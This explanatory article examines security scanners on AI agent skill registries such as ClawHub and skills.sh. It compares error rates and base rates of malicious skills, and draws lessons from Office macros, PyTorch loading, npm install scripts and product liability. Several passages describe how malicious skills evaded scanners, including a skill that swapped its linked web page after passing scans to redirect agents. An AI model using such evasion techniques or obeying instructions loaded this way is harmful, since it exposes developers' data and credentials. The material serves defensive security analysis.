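The dataset's description page, *ClawHub Security Signals*, defines "suspicious" as "review before trusting", not as malicious. For example, the model labeled a helper for the film-collection program Radarr suspicious because the helper can delete media files, which its headline description doesn't make clear. In its summary, the model also described the skill as not malicious.

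The verdicts are also automated. Koc and colleagues have not released human labels, so comparing a scanner with these verdicts measures its agreement with a language model that had already seen the scanner's result. The data cover only skills that were still public. ClawHub had already banned publishers of known malware, so the share of malicious skills among all uploads was probably higher than 0.3%.

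The scanners seldom flag the same skills. Of the 35,600 skills (52.8%) that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner and 468 had flags from all three. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, conclude that each scanner looks for different risks and that none is deficient. The low overlap fits that explanation, but it could also mean that the scanners make many unrelated mistakes. *Context Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared five scanners, including those on ClawHub and skills.sh. In that comparison, 1,629 skills had flags from two scanners and 33 had flags from all five.

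### What a flag says about malice

Of the 25,710 skills that ClawHub judged suspicious or malicious, 206 (0.8%) were malicious. A developer who assumed every flagged skill was malware would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Since OpenClaw blocks the malicious ones, a developer who continues past a Review notice is usually not installing known malware.

The individual scanners differ greatly in what their flags say about malice:

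| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of malicious skills flagged | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 72.8% | 2.9% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 12.6% | 0.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 6.8% | 0.04% |

Of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged, 150 (2.9%) also had a malicious verdict. That rate is low, but it is more than nine times the 0.3% rate among all skills. Among skills without a VirusTotal flag, the rate is 0.09%. The flag is therefore fairly strong evidence that a skill has a malicious verdict, even though such verdicts are rare.

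A VirusTotal flag should change the decision of only one of the three developers in the earlier example. The laptop developer, whose limit was 0.25%, should drop a flagged skill but can install an unflagged one. The developer with the container, whose limit was 25%, can install either, and the one with production keys, whose limit was 0.05%, should install neither. This assumes that the verdicts are correct and that every malicious skill would cause the full loss.

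SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones (6.8%). On these figures, a flagged skill was less likely to be judged malicious than the average skill, although the difference is small in absolute terms (0.04% against 0.3%). But Koc and colleagues counted a missing result as "not flagged", and SkillSpector had no usable result for 1,247 skills. If many of the malicious skills were among these, the 6.8% is a poor measure of what SkillSpector can detect. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran it on 886 malicious skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, and it caught between 52% and 94% of them, depending on its settings.

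### Why advice about access can still be useful

Most of SkillSpector's findings don't concern malware. The most common category, found in 9,641 skills, is access beyond what the skill needs or declares. In the decision rule, such a finding mainly affects the estimate of L, the possible loss, and only indirectly that of p, the chance of harm. A skill with no malicious intent behind it but too much access can still delete the wrong files if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker gives the agent false instructions.

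One skill in the dataset copies meeting notes from the app Granola to local files, using the login from the user's desktop. It received SkillSpector's highest risk score, 100, but also a clean verdict. Both results make sense, because the skill does what its description promises, but a developer with confidential notes might not want an agent to have that access. A well-known OpenClaw maintainer published a controller for Roku televisions that could also take commands through the messaging app Telegram, without clear limits on who could send them. It received a verdict of "suspicious", even though nobody alleged bad intent.

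In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) checked some of ClawHub's flags against this broader standard. Two reviewers with security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scan results. They decided whether each skill raised a definite concern that a person should look into, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| ClawHub scanner | Flags the reviewers agreed with | Reviewers' concerns that it flagged |
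|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 67% | 61% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% |

By this standard, a VirusTotal flag was right about half the time, compared with 2.9% when the test was malice. Much of the difference arises because far more skills deserve a second look than contain malware. The reviewers also found a concern in 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These percentages apply to 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive from March 2026, and may differ for the whole registry.

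A scanner can be right about a skill's access and still present the finding badly. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector's own scoring recommended "do not install" for 45.8% of the ClawHub skills they collected. That recommendation is a poor summary of a finding such as "can read your meeting notes", because the sensible response may be to limit the skill's access instead. ClawHub avoids part of the problem by treating SkillSpector's findings as advisories, which OpenClaw says don't automatically block a skill.

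### Tests on skills with known answers

Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections, some taken from public registries and others made for research. They checked the labels on the real skills by hand and left out cases where the intent was unclear or a legitimate skill was risky. The ranges below come from using three different language models.

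| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 36% | 12% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with a language model | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52% | 17% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 69–94% | 7–22% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 80–88% | 7–14% |
| skill-vetter, a community tool | 92–95% | 6–31% |
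| skillscan-security, a community tool, rules only | 85% | 50% |

Language models helped a great deal, because much of a skill's risk lies in ordinary prose that fixed rules can't interpret. The choice of model also mattered. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter caught only slightly more malicious skills than it did with a much cheaper open model, but it flagged 31% of harmless skills, compared with 6%. If a registry changes its scanner's model, the same label may therefore mean something different.

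These results don't carry over directly to new attacks. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on skills from held-out sources. With fixed settings, Cisco's scanner and SkillSpector each flagged about 1% of the harmless skills, but Cisco's caught only 2.5% of the malicious ones and SkillSpector caught none. SkillSpector's rules had caught half of the malicious skills in the other study. A third scanner, SkillFortify, caught 25% of the malicious skills but also flagged half of the harmless ones.

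The scanners often raised false alarms about skills that access credentials or local data. In the study by Yang and colleagues, such access accounted for 36% of the findings behind false alarms, and it commonly had a legitimate purpose. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its key to the company that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a paper about a library of skills for researchers, describes the same systematic error in scans of that library. To avoid this error, a scanner has to check where the key goes as well as whether the skill reads one.

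The small company Workloft had a similar experience. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) reports that SkillSpector rated 15 skills "do not install", although almost all of them were official plugins. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a later scan of 107 skills, plugins and groups of settings. Alfred and Bob read all 276 serious findings by hand and considered 269 of them false alarms and none of them signs of malice. They still kept the scanner to flag items for a person to check, because it had caught nine of ten bad skills they planted. Both scans used only SkillSpector's rules, without its language model.

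Yang and colleagues examined 1,243 cases in which scanners that used language models let a malicious skill through. In about three-quarters of them, the scanner had found the harmful behaviour but rated it too low or dismissed it. For example, a model might accept the skill's own explanation for a suspicious step. A skill's detailed report may therefore sometimes contain a warning that its badge lacks, provided that the scanner keeps dismissed findings in the report and someone reads it.

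### How rare malicious skills are

In tests by Yang and colleagues, 96% of the skills that skill-vetter flagged with its best model were malicious. That figure depends on the test set, in which an unusually high share of skills, 60%, were malicious. If a scanner with the same hit and false alarm rates checked a registry where 0.3% of skills are malicious, about 4% of the skills it flagged would be malicious.

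The true share of malicious skills is uncertain, and most of the estimates come from companies that sell protection. An academic study by Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, according to Yang and colleagues, who agreed with only 95 of those labels. The security company ESET classified more than 3,000 of about 900,000 skills as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* counted 76 malicious payloads in 3,984 skills. The highest estimate comes from the security company Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, according to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks.

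The table shows what a flag would mean at each of these rates if the scanner caught 93% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones, as skill-vetter did at its best.

| Estimate | Share of skills that are malicious | Chance that a flagged skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.16% | 2% |
| ClawHub's verdicts | 0.3% | 4% |
| ESET | 0.3% | 5% |
| Snyk | 1.9% | 22% |
| Bitdefender, early OpenClaw skills | 17% | 75% |

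The samples, dates and definitions differ, so these rates don't form a trend. But they show that the same flag could have meant probable malware during the first wave of attacks and a small risk a few months later. As a registry removes malicious skills, its remaining warnings become less likely to be right, even if the scanner is as good as before.

At ClawHub's rate of malicious skills, a scanner that caught 93% of them could flag only about one in 3,000 harmless skills and still meet Google's 10% limit on unhelpful warnings. None of the tests above included enough harmless skills to show that a scanner meets that standard. Even ClawHub's own rules, which flagged none of the 591 harmless skills, could still have an actual false alarm rate of around one in 200.

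### Threats the scanners missed

Attackers can also change their skills in response to a scanner. In June 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reported in *The sorry state of skill distribution* that it had got malicious test skills past every scanner it tried: ClawHub's, Cisco's and all three auditors on skills.sh. It said its staff needed less than an hour to create three of the four skills and a few hours for the fourth.

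These results suggest that a Pass is weak evidence that a skill is safe if an attacker is willing to spend an afternoon getting it through. An attacker can run a public scanner repeatedly until a skill passes, and only then publish it. Keeping the scanner private doesn't remove the risk, since the skills.sh auditors are closed services and still passed the test skills. The results don't show that scanners miss every malicious skill, because the testers chose and adjusted their skills to get through.

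Real attackers also got malicious skills onto ClawHub. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two delivered programs that steal data from Macs, and ClawHub had labelled one of these Pass. Another skill was still available in mid-May, although a different security company had publicly identified it in March. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases can't show how often the scanners miss malicious skills, but the delay suggests that a registry should use outside reports when it labels skills, as well as improve its scanners.

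In another demonstration, the security company AIR published a skill that pointed agents to an outside web page, then changed the page after the skill had passed its scans. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. The payload was harmless and collected only email addresses. It is unclear whether "reached" means that each agent installed the skill, ran it or followed the changed instructions. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram, so the number doesn't show how many people relied on a scan result.

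Pinning the skill to its reviewed files wouldn't have helped, because the files didn't change. A registry could rescan such skills regularly, but the page a skill loads could change a minute after each scan. Labeling these skills "loads instructions from a website" would be more accurate, because developers would then know that the audit can't cover everything the skills will do.

Trail of Bits recommends that organisations choose skills from a small, curated collection and avoid public marketplaces for sensitive work. It maintains such a collection, so it has an interest in the advice, but the reasoning applies to any competently run collection. A curator who knows a skill's author and controls its updates has information that isn't in the files. That information matters most for legitimate skills that look alarming. For example, Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for office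 documents load extra code in a way that would be very suspicious in a skill from an unknown author.

### Trust seals and badges

Many developers won't examine any of this evidence and will judge a label by who issued it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to either trusted or distrusted sources. With trusted sources, a net 23% of opinions moved towards the article's position, compared with about 7% with distrusted sources. After four weeks the difference had disappeared, seemingly because students remembered the claim better than its source. A team might likewise remember that a skill "passed" after forgetting who checked it and what they checked for.

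On ClawHub, developers often have little besides the automated review status to judge a skill by. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of listings had neither a star nor a comment in June 2026, while almost all had an automated review status. Developers choosing a skill without comments can't read other people's reviews, which Android users had mostly consulted. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) states that users often install skills without scrutiny because they trust the marketplace, much as participants trusted verified icons in the mock MCP registry.

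Trusting a badge can be a mistake if the badge is easy to get. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) studied TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. Using automated safety tests, he classed 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's checks weren't strict enough to keep them out. A competing programme, BBBOnline, had stricter requirements, and sites with its seal were slightly more likely to be trustworthy than other sites.

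Evidence from the npm registry is more encouraging. For *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (2018), Trockman, Zhou and colleagues studied badges on the pages of 294,941 npm packages and found that those displaying an automatically measured result were mostly reliable. Packages with a badge about up-to-date dependencies tended to have fresher dependencies, and packages with a test coverage badge tended to have more tests. These associations don't show that adding a badge improved a package, and some of the improvements that followed a badge's addition didn't last.

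Scan results share features with both. They come from an automated measurement, like the reliable npm badges, and skills.sh displays them without authors having to apply, which avoids the selection Edelman described. But the maintainer of an ordinary package has little reason to fake up-to-date dependencies, whereas a malicious author needs a Pass and can keep revising a skill until it gets one. A Pass is therefore good evidence that a skill lacks the careless mistakes a scanner looks for, but much weaker evidence that its author is honest.

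### When auditors disagree or sell security products

Taking the majority result from the three auditors on skills.sh would make sense only if they all checked for the same problems with similar accuracy. When one reports a Fail and the other two report Passes, the Fail might reflect a dangerous dependency that the others never looked for, or a rule that misfired, and the two Passes don't establish which.

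Rejecting every skill that any scanner flags is no better as a test for malware. On ClawHub, this rule would flag 35,600 skills, including 156 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal flagged 5,225, including 150 of the malicious ones. Adding the other two scanners would catch six more malicious skills but flag 30,375 more skills in total. For excessive access, however, ignoring a lone flag would be a mistake, because SkillSpector was the only scanner to flag 56% of the suspicious skills.

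Registries could reduce the confusion by labelling each result with what was checked, such as "known malware: none found" and "access: can read your email", so that developers can see the two results don't conflict. When auditors do disagree about the same question, the installer could show the finding itself. If an auditor reported that a skill sends data to a particular address, for example, a developer could check whether it does.

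Disagreement also makes it harder to judge an auditor's motives. Snyk, Socket and Gen all sell security products. Auditors have reason to flag too much, because publicly missing a threat embarrasses a security company, while a false alarm mostly hurts skill authors and developers. Alarming numbers are also good publicity. Zenity (2026) launched its own scanning service in the same press release that announced it had found dozens of malicious skills that evade detection.

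A registry has the opposite incentive, to show fewer warnings, because too many make its whole catalogue look dangerous. These incentives don't prove that any particular result is biased. Snyk gave a Fail to the skill that runs Socket's tool, and anyone could check that the skill's text contained an access token, even though the result might look like rivalry.

Auditors could earn more trust by publishing their own error rates. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams found that people were more persuaded by a speaker who argued against his own interest. A security company that reported "about 95% of the skills we flag are harmless" might be more believable when it warned of a serious threat, although no one appears to have tested this with skill scanners. The error rates should come from independent tests on skills the auditor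 hasn't seen. Yang and colleagues couldn't run the three skills.sh auditors locally because their code is closed, so developers know least about the scanners whose results the skills.sh installer displays.

### Whether a Pass makes developers less careful

A badge can increase risk even if the scanner catches some malicious skills. Suppose a developer used to read every skill before installing it, but now installs those with a Pass unread and rejects those the scanner flags. The developer will install fewer malicious skills only if the scanner catches a larger share of them than the developer did.

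Participants in the mock MCP registry found an average of 29% of the malicious servers when told to look for them. If that rate were typical for skills, most of the scanners that Yang and colleagues tested would do much better than a human reader. ClawHub's own rules, at 7%, would do worse, as would all three scanners in *MaliciousSkillBench*. If an attacker has already tested a skill on the scanner, a developer who relies on the scanner instead of reading the skill would lose a chance to catch the attack and gain nothing. Even a weak scanner helps developers who never read skills anyway.

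Isolating a skill matters more than checking its badge. With the earlier example's figures, the expected loss from an unaudited skill in the container is 20 cents (0.1% of $200). If a Pass persuades the developer to move the skill to the laptop, the expected loss rises 20-fold to about $4 (0.02% of $20,000), even though the scan correctly lowered the estimated probability of a loss. The move could still be worthwhile if the added convenience of working on the laptop is worth at least the extra $3.80 or so.

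No study in this area has measured whether developers grant more access after seeing a Pass. They might, since some alerts have made people trust a compromised agent more. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning developers to see either a Pass or no result for the same harmless skill, then comparing the credentials and isolation in their finished configurations. A third group could see a narrower message, such as "No known malware in these files on May 3. We did not check websites the skill loads later."

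## What happened when a warning became a default or a block

Even a well-worded warning leaves the decision to the developer. Some software makers have warned people about a risk and later changed the default, as Anthropic did when it made automated review standard for many Claude Code users. Office macros, PyTorch model files and package install scripts all went through both stages. They allow only a rough comparison of the two approaches, because nobody randomised the changes and other things changed at the same time.

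### Office macros

A macro is a small program inside an Office document. It can save an accountant hours of copying, but it can also install malware. For years, Office opened downloaded documents with macros switched off and displayed a bar with an "Enable Content" button that turned them on with one click.

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that this click would no longer work for files from the internet. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the new banner, which has a message that Microsoft has blocked the macros because the file's source is untrusted and a "Learn More" button that opens an article about the danger. People can still unblock a file they trust, but they have to leave the document and change a setting in the file's properties.

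The available measurements are of attackers' behavior. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that macro use in the campaigns it tracked fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly puts the number of campaigns using VBA, the main macro language, at just under 70 in October and just over 21 in June. Over the same period, the use of ISO files (disk images) rose by more than 150% and the use of LNK files (Windows shortcuts) by 1,675%, according to Information Security Buzz. Both file types can carry malware past the macro block. Wixey's *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage dwindles?* describes a similar move in data from Sophos, another security company.

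Most of this happened before the block reached ordinary users. Preview users got it in April 2022, and Microsoft withdrew it briefly in July before resuming the rollout on July 27, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*. Attackers may have started to change methods when Microsoft announced its plans, which began with an older kind of macro in October 2021. The comparison also relies on only two months of one company's data, and a 1,675% rise can start from a handful of cases. The figures suggest that attackers expected the block to hurt them, but they are weaker evidence that fewer people ended up with malware.

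The block slowed down legitimate users. The July pause followed complaints from people who couldn't work out how to unblock their files and from others who had to unblock several a day. Proofpoint counted attacks, so its figures don't show how many people overrode the block.

Registries should expect attackers to adapt in the same way. If a registry blocks skills with malicious files, attackers have a reason to put the harmful instructions on a web page that the skill loads later, as AIR did in its demonstration. The block would still be of some use, since attackers presumably preferred macros because they worked well. But the benefit will shrink unless the registry also deals with instructions loaded from web pages.

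### PyTorch's loading function

Opening a pickle file can run code because the file contains instructions for rebuilding a Python object. One instruction can import almost any function available to Python, and another can call it with values from the file. For years, `torch.load`, the PyTorch function that opens saved models, ran these instructions by default.

PyTorch added a safer setting, `weights_only=True`, in late 2022. It permits only a short list of classes and functions, enough to load a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Developers first had to turn it on themselves. PyTorch began warning in version 2.4 that the default would change, and made the safer setting the default in version 2.6, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change*. Version 2.6 came out on January 29, 2025, according to Weekly Project News.

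Files that contain only weights still load under the new default, but a file that contains a whole model object fails with an error. If a file contains something extra, such as a NumPy array, the error message should include instructions for allowing that item. The developer then has to decide whether to allow a named class or function, rather than unsafe loading in general.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) checked how often the safer setting would reject models in 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that had models only in pickle format. In 219 (15.4%), it would reject at least one model. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Many of the rejected functions came from well-known libraries such as NumPy, so most of these rejections were probably false alarms.

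Some maintainers updated their code to load files safely. ONNX Runtime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* describes a change that makes two scripts use safe loading even with older PyTorch versions, where it isn't the default. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, instead switched the safer setting off inside flair's own loading function, because flair's models need functions outside PyTorch's approved list. One of these models has been downloaded more than a million times. Hugging Face's scanner marks parts of it as suspicious, and Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's operations and flair's source code to establish that it was harmless.

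Two projects are too few to show how common each response is. Overrides are also hard to count, because one decision by flair's maintainers restored the old behaviour for everyone who loads a model through flair, including people who don't know the default changed.

An organisation can override such a decision. PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables* (2025) lists one variable that forces safe loading even when the code requests unsafe loading, and another that restores the old default when the code doesn't specify a setting. A similar control in agent tools would let an employer stop a shared project from loosening everyone's permissions.

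The safer default doesn't remove all the risk. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes a flaw in the safe loader that let a specially made file corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0.

### The spread of safetensors

Safetensors, the data-only format that Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem. By April 2026 it was the default format for distributing models on the company's hub, according to *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (Hugging Face, 2026).

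Pickle seems to be much rarer among new models than older ones. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures aren't a before-and-after comparison, because the earlier sample included old repositories, which often kept a pickle copy after adding a safetensors one. Qin and colleagues also checked many doubtful files individually, while Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions.

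*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of adoption, citing an earlier finding that only 6.6% of models used safetensors. That figure may include the many models that hardly anyone downloads.

It is unclear how much security warnings contributed to the change. Safetensors also lets a program read part of a model without loading the whole file, and developers could convert existing models with automated tools. Some may have switched for convenience without thinking about security. Switching still takes some work, and *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) advises developers to verify a model's performance after conversion.

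### Package managers and install scripts

Some packages include scripts that run during installation with the user's full privileges. A developer who mistypes a package's name can therefore run an attacker's code before noticing the mistake, as npm's *Make install scripts opt-in* explains.

npm's warning stage was short and offered little protection. Scripts still ran, and npm listed the packages that needed review at the end of the installation, according to *Install script allowlists* (2026). By then, a malicious script would already have run. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) told developers in June 2026 to use these warnings to prepare for the next version. The following month, GitHub, which owns npm, released version 12 with the scripts off by default, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced.

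Several other package managers had made similar changes earlier, but many still run such code without asking.

| Package manager | What it does by default with code from a dependency | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Composer (PHP) | Asks before activating a new plugin; leaves it inactive if nobody can answer | December 2021 |
| pnpm (JavaScript) | Skips install scripts without approval; since version 11, the installation also fails | January 2025 |
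| Bun (JavaScript) | Skips install scripts, except those of about 400 trusted packages | It first supported installing packages |
| npm (JavaScript) | Skips install scripts without approval | July 2026 |
| pip (Python) | Runs build code if it installs a package from source | No change |
| Cargo (Rust) | Runs build scripts when compiling | No change |

Having to approve install scripts may add only a little work for npm users. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which 2.2% of packages had install scripts and an average package relied on 79 others. If those 79 had scripts at the same rate, installing one package would bring in one or two with scripts. The developer has to approve a script only if its package needs it to work.

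By default, an approval covers only the installed version, so an update needs a new decision, while a refusal covers every version. The same defaults would suit skills, because an update can make an approved skill dangerous.

Developers can also skip the review with one npm command that approves every waiting script. It is unclear how many projects use it. WordPress developers have proposed the strictest alternative, which blocks every dependency's install script and makes the installation fail if an unreviewed one appears. Their patch does this with npm 11 because the project has paused its upgrade to npm 12.

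Blocking install scripts doesn't stop malicious code that runs after installation. On July 14, 2026, attackers published malicious versions of four packages for AsyncAPI, a standard for describing how programs exchange messages. According to Microsoft's *Unpacking AsyncAPI npm supply chain compromise import time payload delivery* (2026), the code ran when a program imported one of the packages, so turning off install scripts didn't stop it. Microsoft considers this a deliberate way to evade security tools that look for install scripts, but it doesn't connect the attack with npm's new default, and one attack isn't enough to show a trend.

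The block still protects build machines that install a package without importing it, but it gives less protection to developers who use the package. Most skills are like the AsyncAPI packages in that their instructions take effect when the agent uses them. A safer default for installation would therefore need to come with limits on what the agent can reach afterwards.

### How suppliers respond to labels

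A label can also influence the people who make a product. If a food company reduces the salt in its soup to avoid a bad label, shoppers who never read labels eat less salt too. Similarly, if a skill's author removes an unnecessary permission to avoid a "High risk" rating, even developers who click through every warning are safer.

Food labels seem to affect both shoppers and manufacturers. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, uses estimates from an earlier meta-analysis, in which traffic-light labels reduced the energy in the packaged food people bought by 6.5% and warning labels by 12.9%, compared with no label. The modellers had no evidence on how these effects change over time, so they assumed the effects would last. Habituation could make the real effects smaller.

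The evidence on manufacturers comes from *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a review that includes 26 articles on whether companies changed their recipes. All but one of the articles on interpretive labels, which indicate whether a food is healthy, found changes. The most commonly reported change was a reduction in sodium. Two studies of labels that gave information without interpreting it found no effect. The size of the changes varied, and companies may also have been responding to other pressures.

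Disclosing a number can sometimes be enough to change how products are made. After American rules required food labels to list trans fats from January 2006, manufacturers reduced or removed them in many products, according to *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children*. Trans fats were also getting a lot of bad publicity, so the change can't all be attributed to the label.

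Warnings on restaurant menus were less successful. New York City required chain restaurants to put a warning icon beside very salty items, but *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* reports that the restaurants offered no fewer of these items about a year later. Suppliers don't always respond quickly, and a year may have been too short to see a change.

Package authors have changed their products too. The developers of esbuild, Sharp, Rollup and several other npm packages now distribute ready-made files for each operating system, so their users don't need install scripts to build them. The defaults in pnpm and Bun gave authors a reason to do this. A more stable interface in Node.js, the program that runs most of these packages, gave them another by making ready-made files easier to maintain. npm's proposal describes the packages that still need scripts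 as a small minority, but includes a request for newer data on how many there are.

Skill registries can pressure authors by making flagged skills harder to find, as skills.sh does. Vercel's announcement of this policy gives no figures for lost installs or for problems that authors fixed. Hiding a skill probably affects people who browse the registry more than those who follow a direct link, but it also works on developers who never read warnings.

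The effect on safety depends on what authors do to get rid of the flag. An honest author can delete an exposed password, but may find it easier to reword a suspicious sentence than to reduce the skill's access. A malicious author can publish the skill again under another name.

A registry could measure these responses with its own records. When an auditor changes the language model behind its scanner, some skills may get a new label even though their files haven't changed. The registry could compare installs of those skills, and their authors' next edits, with those of similar skills whose labels stayed the same. This would give better evidence than a comparison of flagged and unflagged skills, which differ in many other ways.

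### When a warning is better than a block

The defaults described above worked best where most people could do without the risky feature. A model's weights don't need to run system commands, and most packages don't need install scripts. But powerful agent tools are often useful because of the same access that makes them risky. For example, a skill for removing unused cloud servers has to be able to delete servers.

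In the earlier example of the $50 skill, the developer with the container still gains about $47 on average by installing the skill after a warning, while the one with the laptop loses about $265. A block stops both from installing it. It is better overall than a warning only if at least one laptop developer would ignore the warning for every five or six container developers who want the skill. If the container developers can override the block in five minutes, it costs each of them about $5 instead of $47, but some laptop developers will then override it too.

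Blocks based on uncertain labels are especially likely to stop harmless items. In Qin and colleagues' sample, 8,859 pickle files had a Hugging Face scan result. Hugging Face labelled 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless. Hugging Face may already have removed the malicious files, but a block on "unsafe" files in this sample would have stopped only harmless ones, including one in a model with about 600,000 downloads a month.

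Some blocks can also stop security fixes from being installed. pnpm has an optional rule that blocks a release if the evidence of where it came from is weaker than for earlier releases. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found that this rule prevented the latest version from installing for 1.6% of 1,000 popular packages and 7.6% of 997 recently updated ones. The rule would have flagged at most 12% of 4,229 malicious versions. Ten updates for older versions of packages caused more than half of the 92 failed installations, and three of those updates fixed published vulnerabilities.

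Another option is to let the tool run but limit what it can reach. By default, Swift's package manager runs plugins in a sandbox without network access. A command plugin that needs more access must request a specific permission and give a reason, and the developer decides whether to grant it for each package. An agent program could likewise give a powerful skill access to one folder or one website instead of everything the agent can reach.

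Composer's approach to plugins would also work when an agent installs a tool while nobody is watching. If someone is there to answer, Composer asks whether to activate a plugin. Otherwise, it installs the package but leaves the plugin inactive. An agent could likewise download a flagged skill and continue with other work, leaving the skill off until the developer has seen the warning.

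## What the law does with a warning

When a warning lets the developer decide whether to proceed, it also creates a record of that decision. If something goes wrong later, that record can affect who pays, even if the warning didn't change what the developer did. No court appears to have ruled on a case involving a flagged agent skill, so lawyers would have to apply general rules.

### One flagged skill, six parties

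Suppose an online shop's developer sets up an agent to sort customer complaints and finds a skill that summarises them. An auditor has given the skill a Fail because it sends text to an outside server. The developer installs it anyway, on a laptop with access to the customer database. The skill writes good summaries, but it also sends customers' names, addresses and complaints to its author's server. A criminal copies the data from that server and uses it to defraud some of the customers.

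| Party | How the warning may help | How it may hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's author | An honest author can argue that users knew where the text went | An author who saw the finding and fixed nothing looks careless |
| Registry | It can answer a claim that it failed to warn | It knew of the danger and kept offering the skill |
| Maker of the agent software | It can argue that the developer made an informed choice | It foresaw the danger and still let the skill reach the database |
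| Developer | A vague message supports the excuse that the danger wasn't clear | The record shows that the developer continued past a Fail |
| Employer | A documented review of the finding would show some care | Without a review, the record shows that the company ignored a known risk |
| Customer | The record is evidence that somebody knew | The customer never saw the warning, and it may defeat a claim against the registry |

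The customers would probably sue the shop first, because it held their data and because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work. The warning therefore tends to shift the cost from the registry to the employer.

American negligence law uses a version of the same decision rule. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. In the earlier invented example, moving the agent from the laptop to the container reduces the expected loss by about $20 before a warning and about $312 after one. If the move takes half an hour of work costing $30, skipping it becomes negligent only after the warning. Courts seldom have such exact numbers, but a warning can create liability in this way even if it doesn't change what anyone does.

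### Why a warning doesn't excuse an unsafe design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary by the American Law Institute, a private group of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2, a product can be defective because the maker built it wrongly, its design is unsafe, or its instructions or warnings are inadequate. A warning is inadequate if a reasonable one would have reduced foreseeable risks and leaving that warning out makes the product not reasonably safe.

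A good warning defeats a claim that a product lacked adequate warnings, but not necessarily a claim that its design was defective. A California court drew this distinction in *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), saying that the warning is only one factor to weigh in a design case. The legal research company Alexi reproduces the passage.

Comment l, an official note to section 2, goes further. *Remove Child Before Washing* explains that the comment requires a maker to adopt a safer design when one can reasonably remove the risk, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. If no such design is reasonable, an adequate warning is normally enough. The older Restatement favored sellers more, because under its comment j a product was not defective if it was safe when people followed its warning.

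A Texas case tested the newer rule after a man fitted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim and it exploded, causing him permanent brain damage. The tyre carried a prominent warning with a picture of someone being thrown into the air. FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* reports that his lawyer pointed to a safer design that other manufacturers used. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the maker's liability in 1998, even though the man had seen the warning.

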